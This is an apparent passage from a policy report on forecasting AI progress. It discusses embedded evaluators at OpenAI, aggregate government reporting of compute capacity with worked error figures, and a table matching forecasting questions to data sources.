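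*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, to spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models, which is the most damaging limit for forecasters. The full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public will learn only about models that outsiders can already test. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

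Apollo Research, another of the four, has six people at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly how the conditions limit its work. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

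Companies could let evaluators help forecasters more while disclosing little. An evaluator who had seen a company's records could state whether a published outside estimate of a model's compute was right to within a factor of 1.5, without giving the true figure. This check would be looser than an audit, but it would be public and would show outside researchers whether their methods still work on closed models. No company seems to have agreed to this.

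### Publishing totals

Governments could also publish totals for the industry instead of figures for each company. In their plan for measuring research automation, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some metrics confidentially as industry-wide totals. METR's *November 2025 progress report* similarly proposes to assess risk at companies one at a time and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

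Epoch AI's central estimates of computing capacity for five developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The standard error of that sum is about 11 percent if the errors in the five estimates are unrelated, and about 23 percent if they all go in the same direction. The actual standard error is probably in between, because the estimates share inputs.

If a government collected accurate capacity figures from all five companies and published only the sum, outside forecasters would know the total exactly but learn much less about each company. Assuming the errors in their estimates are unrelated, their uncertainty would shrink by about 27 percent for Google DeepMind, which has the widest interval in absolute terms, by about 10 percent for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and by less than 1 percent for SpaceXAI. A rival would learn somewhat more because it could subtract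 its own capacity from the total. OpenAI's uncertainty about Google DeepMind, for example, would shrink by about 34 percent.

That seems a small loss of secrecy for a large gain in public knowledge. But a change in the group of companies could reveal a single company's figure. If a sixth company joined and the government published the total both with and without it, anyone could subtract to get the newcomer's exact figure. Yet forecasters need this overlap to join the old series to the new one. The government could wait until at least two companies were ready to join, or publish only growth rates, each calculated for the companies that reported in both periods.

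Someone must check each company's figures before an official adds them up, because an outsider who doubts the total cannot tell which company's figures caused the problem. A total that leaves out reinforcement learning at every company would also look as authoritative as a complete one.

Totals can also hide a sudden change at one company. If AI's share of research rose from 20 to 60 percent at one developer and stayed the same at four others, a simple average would rise by only eight points. Officials who see the separate figures would notice the change, so a public total can't replace confidential reports. But those officials could add a warning to the total whenever one company's figures moved sharply away from the rest.

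### Which source for which question

Sarma and colleagues argue that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding a single definitive one. They also want AI monitoring to work more like quantitative finance, with many indicators that analysts update as evidence arrives. This advice is sound if the signals are independent, but a forecaster still has to decide which source to start from and which to use as checks.

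The best starting point for training compute would be developers' own reports, because outsiders can no longer see the largest runs, but such reports hardly exist yet. Outside tests are a better source on released models than any developer's own report, although Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

| Forecasting question | Best source | Main weakness |
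|---|---|---|
| How fast is frontier training compute growing? | Developer reports that use the same counting rules every year | No government collects them regularly, and officials would have to keep most of them confidential |
| How much computing capacity do the leading American developers have? | Outside estimates, corrected each year against company accounts | The estimates share inputs, and the accounts rarely include chip counts |
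| How fast are released models improving? | Outside tests, such as METR's time horizons | They miss unreleased models, and long tasks are expensive to build |
| How far has AI taken over AI research? | Developers' internal records, checked by embedded evaluators | Companies define the measures and can redact the evidence |
| How much computing capacity does China have? | Satellite images, trade records and other intelligence | Analysts must guess the chip types and may miss smaller sites |
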